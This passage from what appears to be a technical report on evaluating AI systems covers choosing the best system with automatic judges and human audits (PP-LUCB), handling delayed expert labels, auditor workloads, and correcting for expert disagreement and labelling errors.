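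Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that if nothing limits how an automatic judge's bias varies, any procedure that uses only the judge's scores must, in some cases, pick the wrong system at least half the time, no matter how many scores it collects.

The PP-LUCB algorithm (prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bounds) combines the judge with human audits. It chooses both the system to test and the outputs to audit. Higher scores are better in this algorithm, so a safety tester would use the pass rate as the score.

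1. Test every system once, then compute each system's corrected score and an anytime-valid interval around it.
2. Pick the leader, which has the highest score, and the challenger, which is the rival with the highest upper limit.
3. Run both on new cases and get the judge's verdicts.
4. Request a human audit of each output with a recorded probability that may depend on the verdict but never falls below the floor.
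5. Update the intervals. Stop if the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit, and otherwise return to step 2.

The other systems also get an occasional test, in case the early results were misleading.

In simulations in the March 2026 version of the paper, an audit cost 20 times as much as a judge's verdict. Auditing more where the judge's errors varied most cut the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with uniform auditing. With a gap of 0.10 between the systems, the average cost fell from 1,552 to 809 units. Relying on the judge alone always selected the wrong system, because the simulated bias favoured it. In another simulation, Ao and colleagues made the judge's errors five times as variable in one half of the cases as in the other. Targeting audits saved 21% when the algorithm was given this difference in advance, but only 8% when it had to estimate it from audits.

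Results on real data were mixed. On the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench, the algorithm picked GPT-4 as the best of six models in only 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for a random choice. On customer support tickets, it picked the best of three set-ups in all 40 runs. But the three were about equally accurate. The winner stood out because the score penalised long answers, and a program can measure length without human audits.

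The revision of November 2026 keeps the proof about judges, the corrected estimate and PP-LUCB, but makes the variance-based audit rule optional. Its main text no longer reports the 48–50% saving or the 32% success rate. A new experiment on MT-Bench reveals recorded human judgments one at a time until the algorithm can name a model close enough to the best. The cost was 1,133 units using human judgments alone and 1,098 with help from the judge, a saving of 3%. Auditing by the variance of the judge's errors cost 1,539 units, 36% more than using human judgments alone. That rule uses labels to make every estimate more precise, including estimates that no longer affect the choice. The lower-cost rules choose the label most likely to settle an open comparison.

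The revision also shows how a low audit floor weakens the guarantee. In 1,000 simulated runs with four systems and a floor of 0.05, PP-LUCB never reached its stopping point within 2,000 evaluations. The average interval was still 11 units wide, for a score that can only lie between 0 and 1. The intervals have to allow for a weight of 20 on any audit, even though nearly all the audit probabilities were 0.1 or 0.4. The leading system's average shortfall from the best fell from 0.069 after 100 evaluations to 0.013 after 2,000, but the algorithm couldn't certify the choice. A tester with 300 labels should expect this method to give a reasonable choice without a guarantee. Ao and colleagues also adapt the method to late audits, which the next section covers.

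The largest reduction in labelling in the revision came from skipping cases that can't affect the comparison. Four set-ups sorted 385 questions from bank customers by topic, and all four gave the same answer to 338 of them. Those questions couldn't show which set-up was better, whatever the right answers were. Labelling questions at random took an average of 222 labels to find a set-up within one percentage point of the best. Restricting labelling to the other 47 questions reduced that to 28, and choosing adaptively among them reduced it to 24.

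One label was enough to score all four set-ups there because it gave the correct answer to the question. A specialist's verdict on a dangerous response usually applies only to that response, so a safety tester would save less expert labelling. But if a refusal always counts as a pass, comparing systems on a prompt they all plainly refuse requires no expert.

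## What can be decided while labels are still pending?

Suppose a tester sends experts 100 responses, 20 of which are failures. If the experts label the 80 passes first, the failure rate among the returned labels is 0%. Counting the 20 pending labels first as all passes and then as all failures gives a range of 0 to 20%, which includes the true rate of 20%.

The error is smaller when only some of the failures are late, but it doesn't disappear. A random sample of 300 prompts from the running example contains about 23 failures. If the experts have returned labels for half of the failures and 90% of the passes, the failure rate among the returned labels is about 4.4%, compared with a true rate of 7.6%. A larger sample with the same pattern of delay would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

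### When the delay depends on the verdict

A delay is *independent of the outcome* if failures and passes take equally long to come back among responses that look alike to the tester when they are sent out. In Ao and colleagues' definition, the delay may depend on the experts' workload, the response itself and the judge's score, but not on the experts' verdict. If failures and passes still take different amounts of time after accounting for these factors, the delay is *outcome-dependent*.

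Delays caused by holidays, illness or a backlog of other work are usually independent of the label, but delays caused by escalation or second opinions usually aren't. An expert who thinks a response would help someone build a weapon may have to refer it to a senior colleague, while an obvious refusal needs no further check. Disputes between graders also add a step, as in the Amazon trial described by Gupta and colleagues.

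Suppose the experts disagree about 10% of responses, and half of those turn out to be failures. Of 300 random responses from the running example, 30 are in dispute and contain 15 failures. The other 270 contain only about 8, so a tester who reports before the disputes end will put the failure rate at 2.9%.

The bias can also go the other way. An expert may be able to fail a response on reaching the first dangerous step that would clearly work, but must read the whole response to pass it. Failures then come back early, so the first labels make the model look worse than it is.

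Some delays bias the raw failure rate but are easy to correct. If the specialists for stratum C are slower than the rest, and only half of C's labels are back, the raw failure rate in the random sample is about 5.9%. As long as C's failures and passes take equally long to label, the tester can estimate each stratum's failure rate separately and weight the rates by stratum size, which gives 7.6% on average.

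The returned labels alone don't determine what the pending ones will be. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this for a bank that approves some payments automatically and learns only later which were fraudulent. Two scenarios can have identical returned labels, yet every pending payment is fraudulent in one and legitimate in the other. No rule that uses only the available data can tell them apart, so the bank needs an assumption about the missing labels. A tester with a random sample is better off, because the pending labels are only part of the sample and can distort the result only by a limited amount.

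### Assuming the worst about pending labels

The simplest safe procedure is to compute the estimate twice, first counting all pending labels as passes and then counting them all as failures. The final estimate must lie between the two results. To allow for sampling error as well, the tester takes the lower confidence limit from the first calculation and the upper limit from the second. For the 100 responses above, this gives a range of 0 to about 29%.

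In a stratified sample, some pending labels can move the estimate much more than others. Under the Neyman division of 90, 136 and 74 labels among A, B and C, one pending label can move it by 0.67 percentage points in A, 0.22 in B and 0.14 in C. Five pending labels add 3.3 points to the range if they are in A, but only 0.7 if they are in C. If the tester can ask the experts to rush only a few responses, those from A should come first.

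Ao and colleagues use the same idea when an automatic judge has graded every response and experts audit some of them. For each system, they widen the interval on both sides by

P/(p × N),

where P is the number of pending audits, N is the number of responses the judge has graded and p is the audit floor. An expert's score can differ from the judge's by at most 1, and dividing by an audit probability of at least p makes that difference at most 1/p. Averaged over N responses, each pending audit can move the estimate by no more than 1/(p × N).

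With 10,000 graded responses, a uniform audit probability of 3% and 30 audits pending, the extra width is 10 percentage points on each side. With a minimum audit probability of 1%, it would be 30 points for the same number of pending audits.

A tester can use the judge's verdicts to narrow this range. While an audit is pending, the estimate uses the judge's verdict for that response. The expert's label can only raise the estimated failure rate if the judge passed the response, and can only lower it if the judge flagged the response. Suppose the judge passed 24 of the 30 pending responses and flagged 6. At the uniform 3% probability, the estimate can then rise by at most 8 points or fall by at most 2.

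This procedure works for any kind of delay, including one that depends on the verdict, but it still requires known selection probabilities. It is most useful near the end of a round, when few labels are missing. Just after the third batch of 100 goes out, a third of the labels are pending, and the range is more than 33 points wide.

### Using only the unbroken run of finished labels

The tester can instead put the responses in the order they went out and use only those before the first response whose label is still pending. A response the tester chose not to audit counts as finished at once. Ao and colleagues use this rule in their simulation of a review queue, described below.

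The rule ignores any label that arrives while an earlier one is still pending. This keeps quick labels from being overrepresented, because a slow failure excludes every label after it until its own arrives. However, the rule can leave very few labels to use. If the 80 passes and 20 failures are in random order and all the failures are pending, the unbroken run contains fewer than four passes on average. Even an ordinary exact interval after four passes extends to a failure rate of 60%.

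The rule allows delays that depend on the outcome, but the tester has to fix the order before seeing any verdicts. The interval also has to hold for every possible length of the run at once, as an anytime-valid interval does, because the length now depends on the results. With three batches, it is enough to treat each batch as a single unit and use the 98.3% intervals described earlier.

Suppose the tester takes three simple random samples of 100 and looks at the results once, in week six. The first two batches are complete, with 15 failures, and the third has 10 labels pending. The finished batches give a range of 3.0% to 12.0% for the failure rate. If the returned labels from all three batches include 21 failures, the worst-case procedure gives 4.1% to 13.8%, which is slightly wider. With only two labels pending and 22 failures so far, it would give 4.4% to 11.1%, which is narrow enough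 to make the third batch worth including. The tester should choose between the two procedures before seeing the results, because choosing the more convenient interval afterwards weakens the guarantee.

If a tester uses only the unbroken run of labels before the first pending one, how much they lose depends on why labels are late. If one team works through a single queue in order, nearly all the pending labels are at the end, and the tester loses little. If disputed responses go to a separate panel while the main team carries on, there will be gaps near the start, and the tester can't use the labels that have already arrived for later responses.

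### Processing labels in order of arrival

If the delay is independent of the outcome, the tester can use each label as soon as it returns and ignore the pending ones, because within a stratum the next label to arrive is as likely to be a failure as any other.

The same reasoning applies to tests based on bets, as long as the tester fixes each bet before seeing the label it concerns. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, describe such a test for a question-answering service, which raises an alarm if the service misses correct answers more often than a certified limit allows. They state that the method covers late labels while the system under test stays fixed. An operator can also decide in advance to leave a question unlabeled, and the test then places no bet on it. But dropping a question because its label is late could bias the test, since the delay may be related to the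 answer.

Here is what each procedure requires.

| Procedure | Can the delay depend on the verdict? | What else it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for pending labels | Yes | Known selection probabilities | A wide range when many labels are pending |
| Unbroken run | Yes | An order fixed in advance and an interval valid for every run length | Finished labels behind a gap go unused |
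| Order of arrival | No | Separate treatment of groups with different delays | A biased result if the assumption is wrong |

It is hard to check from a few hundred labels whether labeling speed is independent of failure. A finished batch of 100 random responses contains about eight failures, so finding four in the faster half of the labels and four in the slower half would be weak evidence of independence. A record of which responses needed a second opinion is more useful.

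The tester can also keep a label's delay from depending on the verdict by making every delay the same. For example, the experts' coordinator could release each label exactly 14 days after the request, even if the expert finished on day two. This works as long as every expert meets the deadline. The tester waits longer for labels that were finished early, and has to use the worst-case procedure for any label that misses the deadline.

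Pending labels can still help the tester choose the next batch. If failures tend to take longer to label, and 14 of 34 labels from C are late while none from A are, C probably contains more failures. The tester can safely send more prompts from C, but shouldn't count late labels as failures when estimating the failure rate.

### How PP-LUCB copes with late audits

PP-LUCB, the algorithm from the previous section that combines a judge with human audits to pick the best system, can keep testing while audits are pending. It updates the judge's average immediately and the correction only when an audit returns. Ao and colleagues proved that if the worst-case term is added to PP-LUCB's intervals, its chance of certifying the wrong system stays below the chosen limit, whether or not the delay depends on the verdict.

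Their limit on the extra waiting time does need independence. Let T be the maximum number of steps and η the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. The tester finds a delay d that any one audit exceeds with probability at most η/T. With probability at least 1 − η, PP-LUCB then stops at most d steps later than it would have with immediate labels. If a test has at most 300 steps, η is 10%, and delays average 2.3 steps and follow the geometric distribution used in their experiment, d can be 22 steps. The bound is much longer than the average delay because one very late audit can delay the decision.

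In the November revision, Ao and colleagues instead prove that PP-LUCB eventually stops if the delay has a fixed upper limit, even when the delay depends on the verdict. If the algorithm requests at most one audit per step, that limit also caps how many audits can be pending. The worst-case term then shrinks as 1/N, faster than the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Late labels therefore hardly matter in a long test, but a test with 300 labels, requested 100 at a time, is too short for this to apply.

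In the March version, Ao and colleagues also report an experiment with real language models and simulated delays. They tried delays of up to 10 steps, delays averaging 2.3 steps, and delays that were usually short but occasionally as long as 50 steps. PP-LUCB picked the better of two models in all 60 trials, and the median extra wait for each type of delay was between 0 and 3 steps.

The test was very easy, though. One model was always right and the other was right about 7% of the time, so comparing a single answer from each would have identified the better model about 93% of the time. Ao and colleagues chose this large gap so that the algorithm would stop quickly and they could check whether its intervals remained valid. The results provide little evidence about comparing two systems with failure rates of 7.6% and 6.1%. The experiment also omitted the most worrying case, in which the delay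 depends on the verdict.

Older evidence suggests that methods of this kind can work with late labels. *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) used *duelling bandits*, which compare two systems at a time and use the results to choose the next pair. On 13 datasets of human judgments about translations, summaries and other generated text, the best algorithm found the top system with 80% fewer judgments than comparing all pairs equally often. The approach also tolerated delayed feedback. But RMED, one of the best algorithms, needed between 864 and 24,132 judgments, depending on the dataset, so a delay of 100 labels is at most about an eighth of such a test, compared with a third of the budget in the running example.

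### When requesting more labels delays the answer

A tester can also cause delays by requesting labels faster than the experts can supply them. Ao and colleagues simulated this with four systems whose true average scores were 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50. The judge was biased and scored the second-best system highest.

The simulation sends responses from the four systems in a fixed rotation, at a rate of 0.6 or 1.1 per unit of time. It selects 40%, 70% or 100% of them at random for audit. One or two auditors review the selected responses in order from a single queue. An auditor takes one unit of time to pass a response and five to fail one, so the delay depends strongly on the verdict. The test uses only the unbroken run of finished responses for each system. It ends when it can certify that a system is within 0.05 of the best, or after 20,000 responses.

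On average, 60% of the responses are passes, so an audit takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 units of an auditor's time. The work arriving in each unit of time is therefore

2.6 × submission rate × share audited.

If this figure is more than the number of auditors, the queue keeps growing. The workload in the table is this figure divided by the number of auditors, so a workload above 1 is an overload.

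| Submission rate | Auditors | Share audited | Workload per auditor | Runs certified, out of 200 | Average audits pending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 40% | 0.62 | 183 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 70% | 1.09 | 199 | 832 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 1.56 | 133 | 6,593 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 40% | 0.31 | 183 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 70% | 0.55 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 100% | 0.78 | 200 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 40% | 1.14 | 165 | 821 |
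| 1.1 | 1 | 70% | 2.00 | 16 | 6,976 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 100% | 2.86 | 0 | 13,005 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 40% | 0.57 | 183 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 70% | 1.00 | 200 | 77 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 100% | 1.43 | 169 | 5,177 |

At the higher submission rate, a single auditor can't keep up with any of the three audit shares. Auditing 40% of responses led to a certified choice in 165 of 200 runs, compared with 16 runs when auditing 70% and none when auditing everything. Adding a second auditor raised these counts to 183, 200 and 169. Every certified choice was within 0.05 of the best system, but the second-best system also meets that standard.

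A rough calculation shows that heavier auditing did worse because it needed more audits than one auditor could finish in time. At the higher arrival rate, 20,000 responses take about 18,200 units of time to arrive, and one auditor can finish about 7,000 audits in that time. Judging from the costs in the runs without a backlog, the test needed roughly 5,800 audits on average when it audited 40% of responses, 9,000 when it audited 70%, and 12,200 when it audited everything.

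The contrast is partly due to the type of interval used in the simulation. Its width depends mainly on how many responses are finished, and much less on how many of those have an expert label. With 40% auditing, 7,000 audits finish about 17,500 responses, but with full auditing they finish only 7,000. Yet the ordinary standard error of the best system's score would be about 0.011 in both cases, so a different interval might have made heavy auditing look less harmful. The extra requests would still have been useless, because the auditor had no time to fulfil them.

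The extra requests also cost money. Ao and colleagues charged 1 unit for each judged response and 10 for each audit, including audits still pending at the end. With one auditor at the higher rate, 40% auditing cost an average of about 81,000 units and full auditing about 220,000. In the fully audited runs, the auditor needed another 33,800 units of time after the last response to clear the queue.

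Deng found a similar trade-off in fraud review, using public datasets and simulated audits. Running too few audits made it slower to gather enough evidence to automate a decision, but running too many eventually increased the reviewers' total workload. An audit adds work as soon as it starts, while its evidence arrives only after the delay.

### Expert hours in the running example

The same calculation applies to a small panel. The ten part-time experts from the earlier example can provide 300 hours in six weeks, enough for 300 labels at an hour each. Now suppose a pass takes one hour and a failure takes five, as in the simulation.

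| Where the prompts come from | Average hours per label | Labels finished in six weeks | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | 1.30 | 230 | 17 |
| Stratum A | 1.04 | 288 | 3 |
| Stratum B | 1.40 | 214 | 21 |
| Stratum C | 2.60 | 115 | 46 |

A tester who requests 300 random labels would still have about 70 pending after six weeks. Under the worst-case procedure, these alone would add 23 points to the range. If the experts work through the batch in order, the tester can do better by using the unbroken run of about 230 completed labels, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 for all 300.

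Stratum C is still the best place to look for failures, but it yields only about twice as many as B per hour, compared with four times as many per label. Labelling therefore slows down as the search succeeds and moves towards C. At this pace, a batch of 100 from C would take more than five weeks, so a schedule with three equal rounds would fail in the second round. The tester needs to plan batches in expert hours as well as in labels.

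For estimation, the tester can use the cost rule from the section on dividing the budget, with expert hours as the cost. This reduces C's share of the labels from about 25% to 18%.

### What to do in the meantime

While waiting, the tester can send another batch, save the remaining labels or stop. Sending another batch makes sense if the experts would otherwise be idle, but it means choosing prompts with less information. Suppose labels always take two weeks, however many the tester requests. With three batches of 100, sent one at a time, the tester has 100 labels when choosing the second batch and 200 when choosing the third. With five weekly batches of 60, the tester has no labels when choosing the first two, then 60, 120 and 180 for the rest. On average, the tester chooses each prompt with 72 earlier labels in the overlapping plan and 100 when waiting, so overlapping the batches doesn't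 make the test more adaptive.

If the experts are already working at full capacity, sending more responses only lengthens the queue. Holding them back is better because the tester can still change which ones to send. Some expert time also needs to stay free for disputes. If each label takes an hour and one response in ten needs an extra hour from another expert, 300 hours will cover about 270 labels.

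When there is a backlog, the tester can ask the experts to reorder their work. Ao and colleagues advise auditing the leading system and its closest challengers first. This reordering is compatible with the worst-case procedure. With the order-of-arrival procedure, the tester would have to analyse each system separately. With the unbroken run, reordering helps only if each system has its own run.

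Stopping early is safe if the pending labels can't change the decision. Suppose the developer has agreed in advance to delay release if 30 or more of 300 random responses are failures. The tester can report that the release should be delayed as soon as the 30th failure comes back, even if 100 labels are still pending. If 285 labels are back and 14 are failures, the total can't exceed 29, so the tester can report that the model has stayed below the limit. With 250 labels back and 12 failures, the total could still reach 62, so the tester has to wait.

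Decisions that can't wait for labels need a default. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for models already in use. The system requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is within an allowed limit, the model keeps running, with minor adjustments where needed. Otherwise, the system stops relying on the model's answers and hands cases to people, then requests more labels, returns to an earlier version or retrains the model. In tests on two image datasets and one synthetic dataset, with simulated label delays, the model almost never ran without this handoff while its error rate was above the limit.

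The guarantee requires the labeled cases to be a uniform random sample of recent cases. If cases with late labels are more often errors, the cases labeled by the time the system computes its upper limit are not such a sample, and the limit may be too low. A tester who borrows this approach should therefore count cases with late labels as failures before comparing the limit with the release threshold, so that a large backlog delays the release instead of making the model look safe.

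Labels that arrive after the decision still matter. Ao and colleagues distinguish the time when a test can stop from the time when the last requested audit comes back. Experts still have to complete any audits still pending when the test stops, and the tester still has to pay for them. If failures take longer to judge, the late labels will also contain a higher proportion of failures than the earlier ones, which gives the developer more to fix even when the release decision stands.

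## What if the experts disagree or make mistakes?

All the methods described so far assume that expert labels are correct. The selection algorithm of Ao and colleagues, for example, treats each human audit as an unbiased sample of the real outcome. If specialists flag some harmless responses or apply different standards, their mistakes carry over into the measured failure rate, however well the tester chose the prompts.

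### How far specialists agree

Researchers usually report agreement with either a chance-corrected measure or the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). Kappa, used earlier to compare judges with people, and the similar *Krippendorff's alpha* are chance-corrected, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The ICC is for scores on a scale, and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the graders.

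Expert agreement was high in a small test on chemical and biological risks. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to score 50 conversations in which an automated attacker pressed a model for dangerous help, and 50 answers to hazardous technical questions. The intraclass correlation was 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers, and kappa for the experts' verdicts was 0.71 and 0.68, respectively. The much larger Amazon trial could have given firmer evidence, but Gupta and colleagues report no agreement statistic in their main text. McCaslin and colleagues ask for one in their reporting checklist.

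Results in mental health vary widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight scales after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicide, and least on those about ADHD. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning single chatbot replies were, with an ICC of 0.31.

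By contrast, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, reported an alpha of 0.77. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations, using a form with 30 specific items. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and had practised together. Jafari's team had deliberately chosen psychiatrists with different backgrounds and asked them about broad qualities such as empathy. Narrow questions and shared training probably raise agreement, but when two of Bentley's clinicians disagreed, the most common split was still between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

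*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases in HealthBench, a general medicine dataset of model answers that doctors graded against yes-or-no criteria. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), clinicians working with the company agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response to a distressed user was desirable. If half the responses were undesirable, that agreement would be a kappa of only about 0.4 to 0.5.

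In cybersecurity, how much experts agreed depended on what they were grading. For *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts graded 192 model analyses of web attacks. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on whether the model had identified the attacker's intent but 0.24 on whether its reasoning was complete. For *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two of the researchers graded answers about software security, with a kappa of about 0.4. In both studies, the graders judged the quality of the answers, not their harm.

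None of these figures is an error rate, because two experts can agree and both be wrong. They also depend on how common failures are. For example, two experts might each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of passes, making their mistakes independently. In a pool where half the responses are failures, their kappa would be 0.72, close to the figures for the chemical and biological experts. In a pool where 1% are failures, the same experts would agree on 90% of responses, but their kappa would be 0.13.

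### False alarms swamp rare failures

The next table shows what such experts would report for the running example.

| Stratum | True failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.90% | 4.95% | 5.85% |
| B | 10% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| C | 40% | 36% | 3% | 39% |
| Whole pool | 7.6% | 6.8% | 4.6% | 11.5% |

In A, the reported rate is nearly six times the true one, and 85% of the flagged responses are harmless. In C, the mistakes almost cancel out. A panel can therefore look accurate on a sample with many failures even when its labels would be useless for measuring a rare failure.

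When failures are rare, false alarms matter far more than missed failures, as the simulations in *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) show for medical tests. If the experts caught every failure in A, the reported rate would barely change, to 5.95%. If they instead cut their false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall to 1.9%.

A false alarm rate of 5% may be too pessimistic for A. If most of its responses are plain refusals, experts will rarely flag them by mistake. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed on borderline ones, so error rates probably differ between strata.

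### Correcting for known error rates

If the tester knows how often experts make each kind of mistake, the standard correction is

true failure rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f),

where s is the share of failures the experts catch and f is the share of passes they wrongly flag. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same formula to people grading AI answers. For stratum A, it gives (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 1%, which is correct.

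The corrected rate depends almost entirely on the tester's estimate of f. It is 2.2% if the tester believes f is 4%, but −0.2% if the tester believes f is 6%. An equally large mistake about s makes almost no difference.

Chance alone can also push the corrected rate below zero. With 300 labels from A, the experts have a 23% chance of flagging fewer than 5% of the responses, which makes the corrected rate negative even if the tester knows f exactly. Rounding negative results up to zero raises the average estimate to about 1.3% here, which is too high. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found the same upward bias in simulations with true rates of 5% or less and false alarm rates of 5% or more.

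In practice the tester has to estimate f too, by giving experts responses already known to be passes. With 100 of these, the standard error is 2.2 points for f and 3.0 points for the corrected rate, which is three times the rate itself. With 1,000 known passes, the standard error of the corrected rate would still be 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 if experts never made mistakes. The known passes also have to resemble the rest of the pool, because obvious refusals would make f look too low.

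An antibody survey had this problem. About 1.5% of its tests were positive, but the false positive rate came from only 371 samples known to be negative, three of which had tested positive. When *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020) corrected the result by several methods, all but one of the confidence intervals included zero, so the survey might have found no real cases.

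A confidence interval should therefore include the uncertainty about the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for an automatic classifier, and the same steps work for experts:

1. Resample the graded items at random, with replacement, and compute a new reported rate.
2. Draw new values of s and f from the range that the calibration data support.
3. Apply the correction.
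4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

The correction can't help if the graders miss everything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge flagged nothing in a batch of responses where people later confirmed 23 defects, and the formula gave a rate of zero or less. The same problem would occur if a panel of experts didn't recognise a new kind of danger.

### When the graders change between batches

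If the same experts grade every batch by the same standard, their mistakes at least stay consistent. But when batches are weeks apart, experts may drop out or join, or the tester may revise the grading rubric after seeing the first disputes. The allocation rule then treats any resulting change in the labels as new information about the model.

The second batch in the section on dividing the budget had 49 prompts from A, 45 from B and 6 from C. With accurate labels, the batched version of TS-Neyman then chose 12 prompts from A, 58 from B and 30 from C for the third batch. If a new panel grades the second batch and wrongly flags 8% of passing responses, it flags about four responses from A, where the first panel had flagged none, so A appears much more variable. The third batch then has 61 prompts from A, 30 from B and 9 from C, so A gets about five times as many labels even though the stored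 responses haven't changed.

A search for failures has the same weakness. If the chemists on the panel are stricter than the biologists, the search drifts towards chemistry.

Differences between graders can matter even when they explain little of the variance in labels. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that which physician did the grading explains only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench labels, but by their figures, physicians' pass rates have a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If one physician graded the first round and another the second, their pass rates would typically differ by about 9 points. With ten different physicians in each round, the difference would be about 3 points. These differences would probably be smaller in a pool with few failures, but the failure rate in the running example is only 7.6%. One of Jin's three experts scored the models' defences about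 11 points lower out of 100 than the other two did.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated using a separate group of raters for each batch. The groups' different habits added variance, so comparisons between models needed a larger budget to reach a significant result. In one analysis of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

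### Keeping the standard fixed

Bentley's team rotated its graders and checked their agreement after every 30 conversations. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.81 for the first set, 0.78 for the first two together and 0.77 for all three. The graders also got feedback after each set, so we can't tell how far they would have drifted without it. This check can also miss a change that all the graders share, because if all six had become stricter together, they would still have agreed with one another.

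Repeating some responses in every batch can reveal a shared change in grading, because the responses stay the same and only the grading can differ. The repeats should look like any other item, and ideally go to experts who haven't seen them. Testers need many repeats. If a new panel wrongly flags 8% of passes, it has a 19% chance of flagging none of 20 repeated passes, and a 4% chance of flagging none of 40. Borderline responses reveal a change with fewer repeats, because graders differ most on them. But testers need a random sample of earlier responses to measure how much the change moves the failure rate.

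If the tester randomly assigns the responses in each batch among the same experts, a strict grader affects all the strata about equally, which helps keep that strictness from skewing the choice of what to test next. Using many graders also helps, because one person's strictness doesn't average out, however many responses that person labels. Where only chemists can grade chemistry, the tester can still randomize within each specialty. But to tell strict chemists from a model that is bad at chemistry, the tester will need some responses that both chemists and other experts can judge.

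OpenAI warns that as its definitions of good and bad behaviour evolve, future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. If testers have to change the rubric between rounds, they can ask experts to regrade a random sample from the earlier batches under the new version.

When comparing two systems, the same expert should grade both systems' responses to a prompt. If the experts in the table make the same mistakes with both systems, the reported gap between failure rates of 7.6% and 6.1% shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.3, but the order stays the same. Experts may not make the same mistakes with both, since Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed more about some models' responses than others'.

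### 300 responses once or 150 twice?

A second label on the same response reduces the effect of one expert's mistake. For estimating an average, though, labelling a new response helps more, as *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out. In the running example, if the tester averages the two labels, 150 responses labelled twice (300 labels) give the same precision as about 200 labelled once. Averaging doesn't remove the false alarms, because the average of two biased labels is also biased.

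Second labels are more useful when the tester counts a failure only if both experts flag it. If each expert catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of passes, and their mistakes are independent, this rule catches 81% of failures and wrongly flags 0.25% of passes. As *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2024) notes for medical tests, the rule misses more true cases and usually underestimates the rate. But the second expert needs to label only the responses that the first one flagged, which saves most of the extra work.

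The next table compares the plans for a random sample from the whole pool, where the true failure rate is 7.6%. Each plan uses about 300 labels. The last column combines the bias with the standard error.

| Plan | Average result | Standard error (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 responses once, uncorrected | 11.5% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 150 twice, labels averaged | 11.5% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
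| 150 twice, both must flag | 6.4% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 300 once, corrected with known s and f | 7.6% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 269 once, flagged ones checked by a second expert | 6.4% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Having a second expert check the flagged responses works best, and the tester doesn't need to know the error rates. However, this relies on the experts making different mistakes. If the second expert repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the average result is about 8.5%, still much better than 11.5%, but the check helps little if the second expert repeats nearly all of them. It also takes longer, because flagged responses have to be sent out for a second review.

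The tester should still get second labels on a random sample of passes to look for missed failures. Even then, two labels per response aren't enough to calculate the error rates. They give two independent numbers, the share of responses that both experts flag and the share that only one flags, but there are three unknowns: s, f and the true failure rate. A third label on some responses can supply the missing number if the experts make mistakes independently.

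### When there is no single right answer

So far, we have assumed that every response has a true label, which experts sometimes get wrong. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists in their study and concluded that much of their disagreement came from judging responses by different criteria. One psychiatrist first considered whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the user to seek help, and the third about whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances.

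The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about whether the chatbot had stated its limits. One gave high marks only if it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the responses that the more lenient psychiatrist scored 4 out of 5, the stricter one scored 96% a 2. More careful grading wouldn't remove this disagreement, because both were applying their standards consistently.

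HealthBench points to a different cause of disagreement, unclear conversations. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but on only about 13% of cases with genuine medical uncertainty, the same as for cases with no uncertainty. Filling in the missing context might settle some disputes, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't distinguish consistent differences of opinion from carelessness. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time for one borderline type of breast biopsy.

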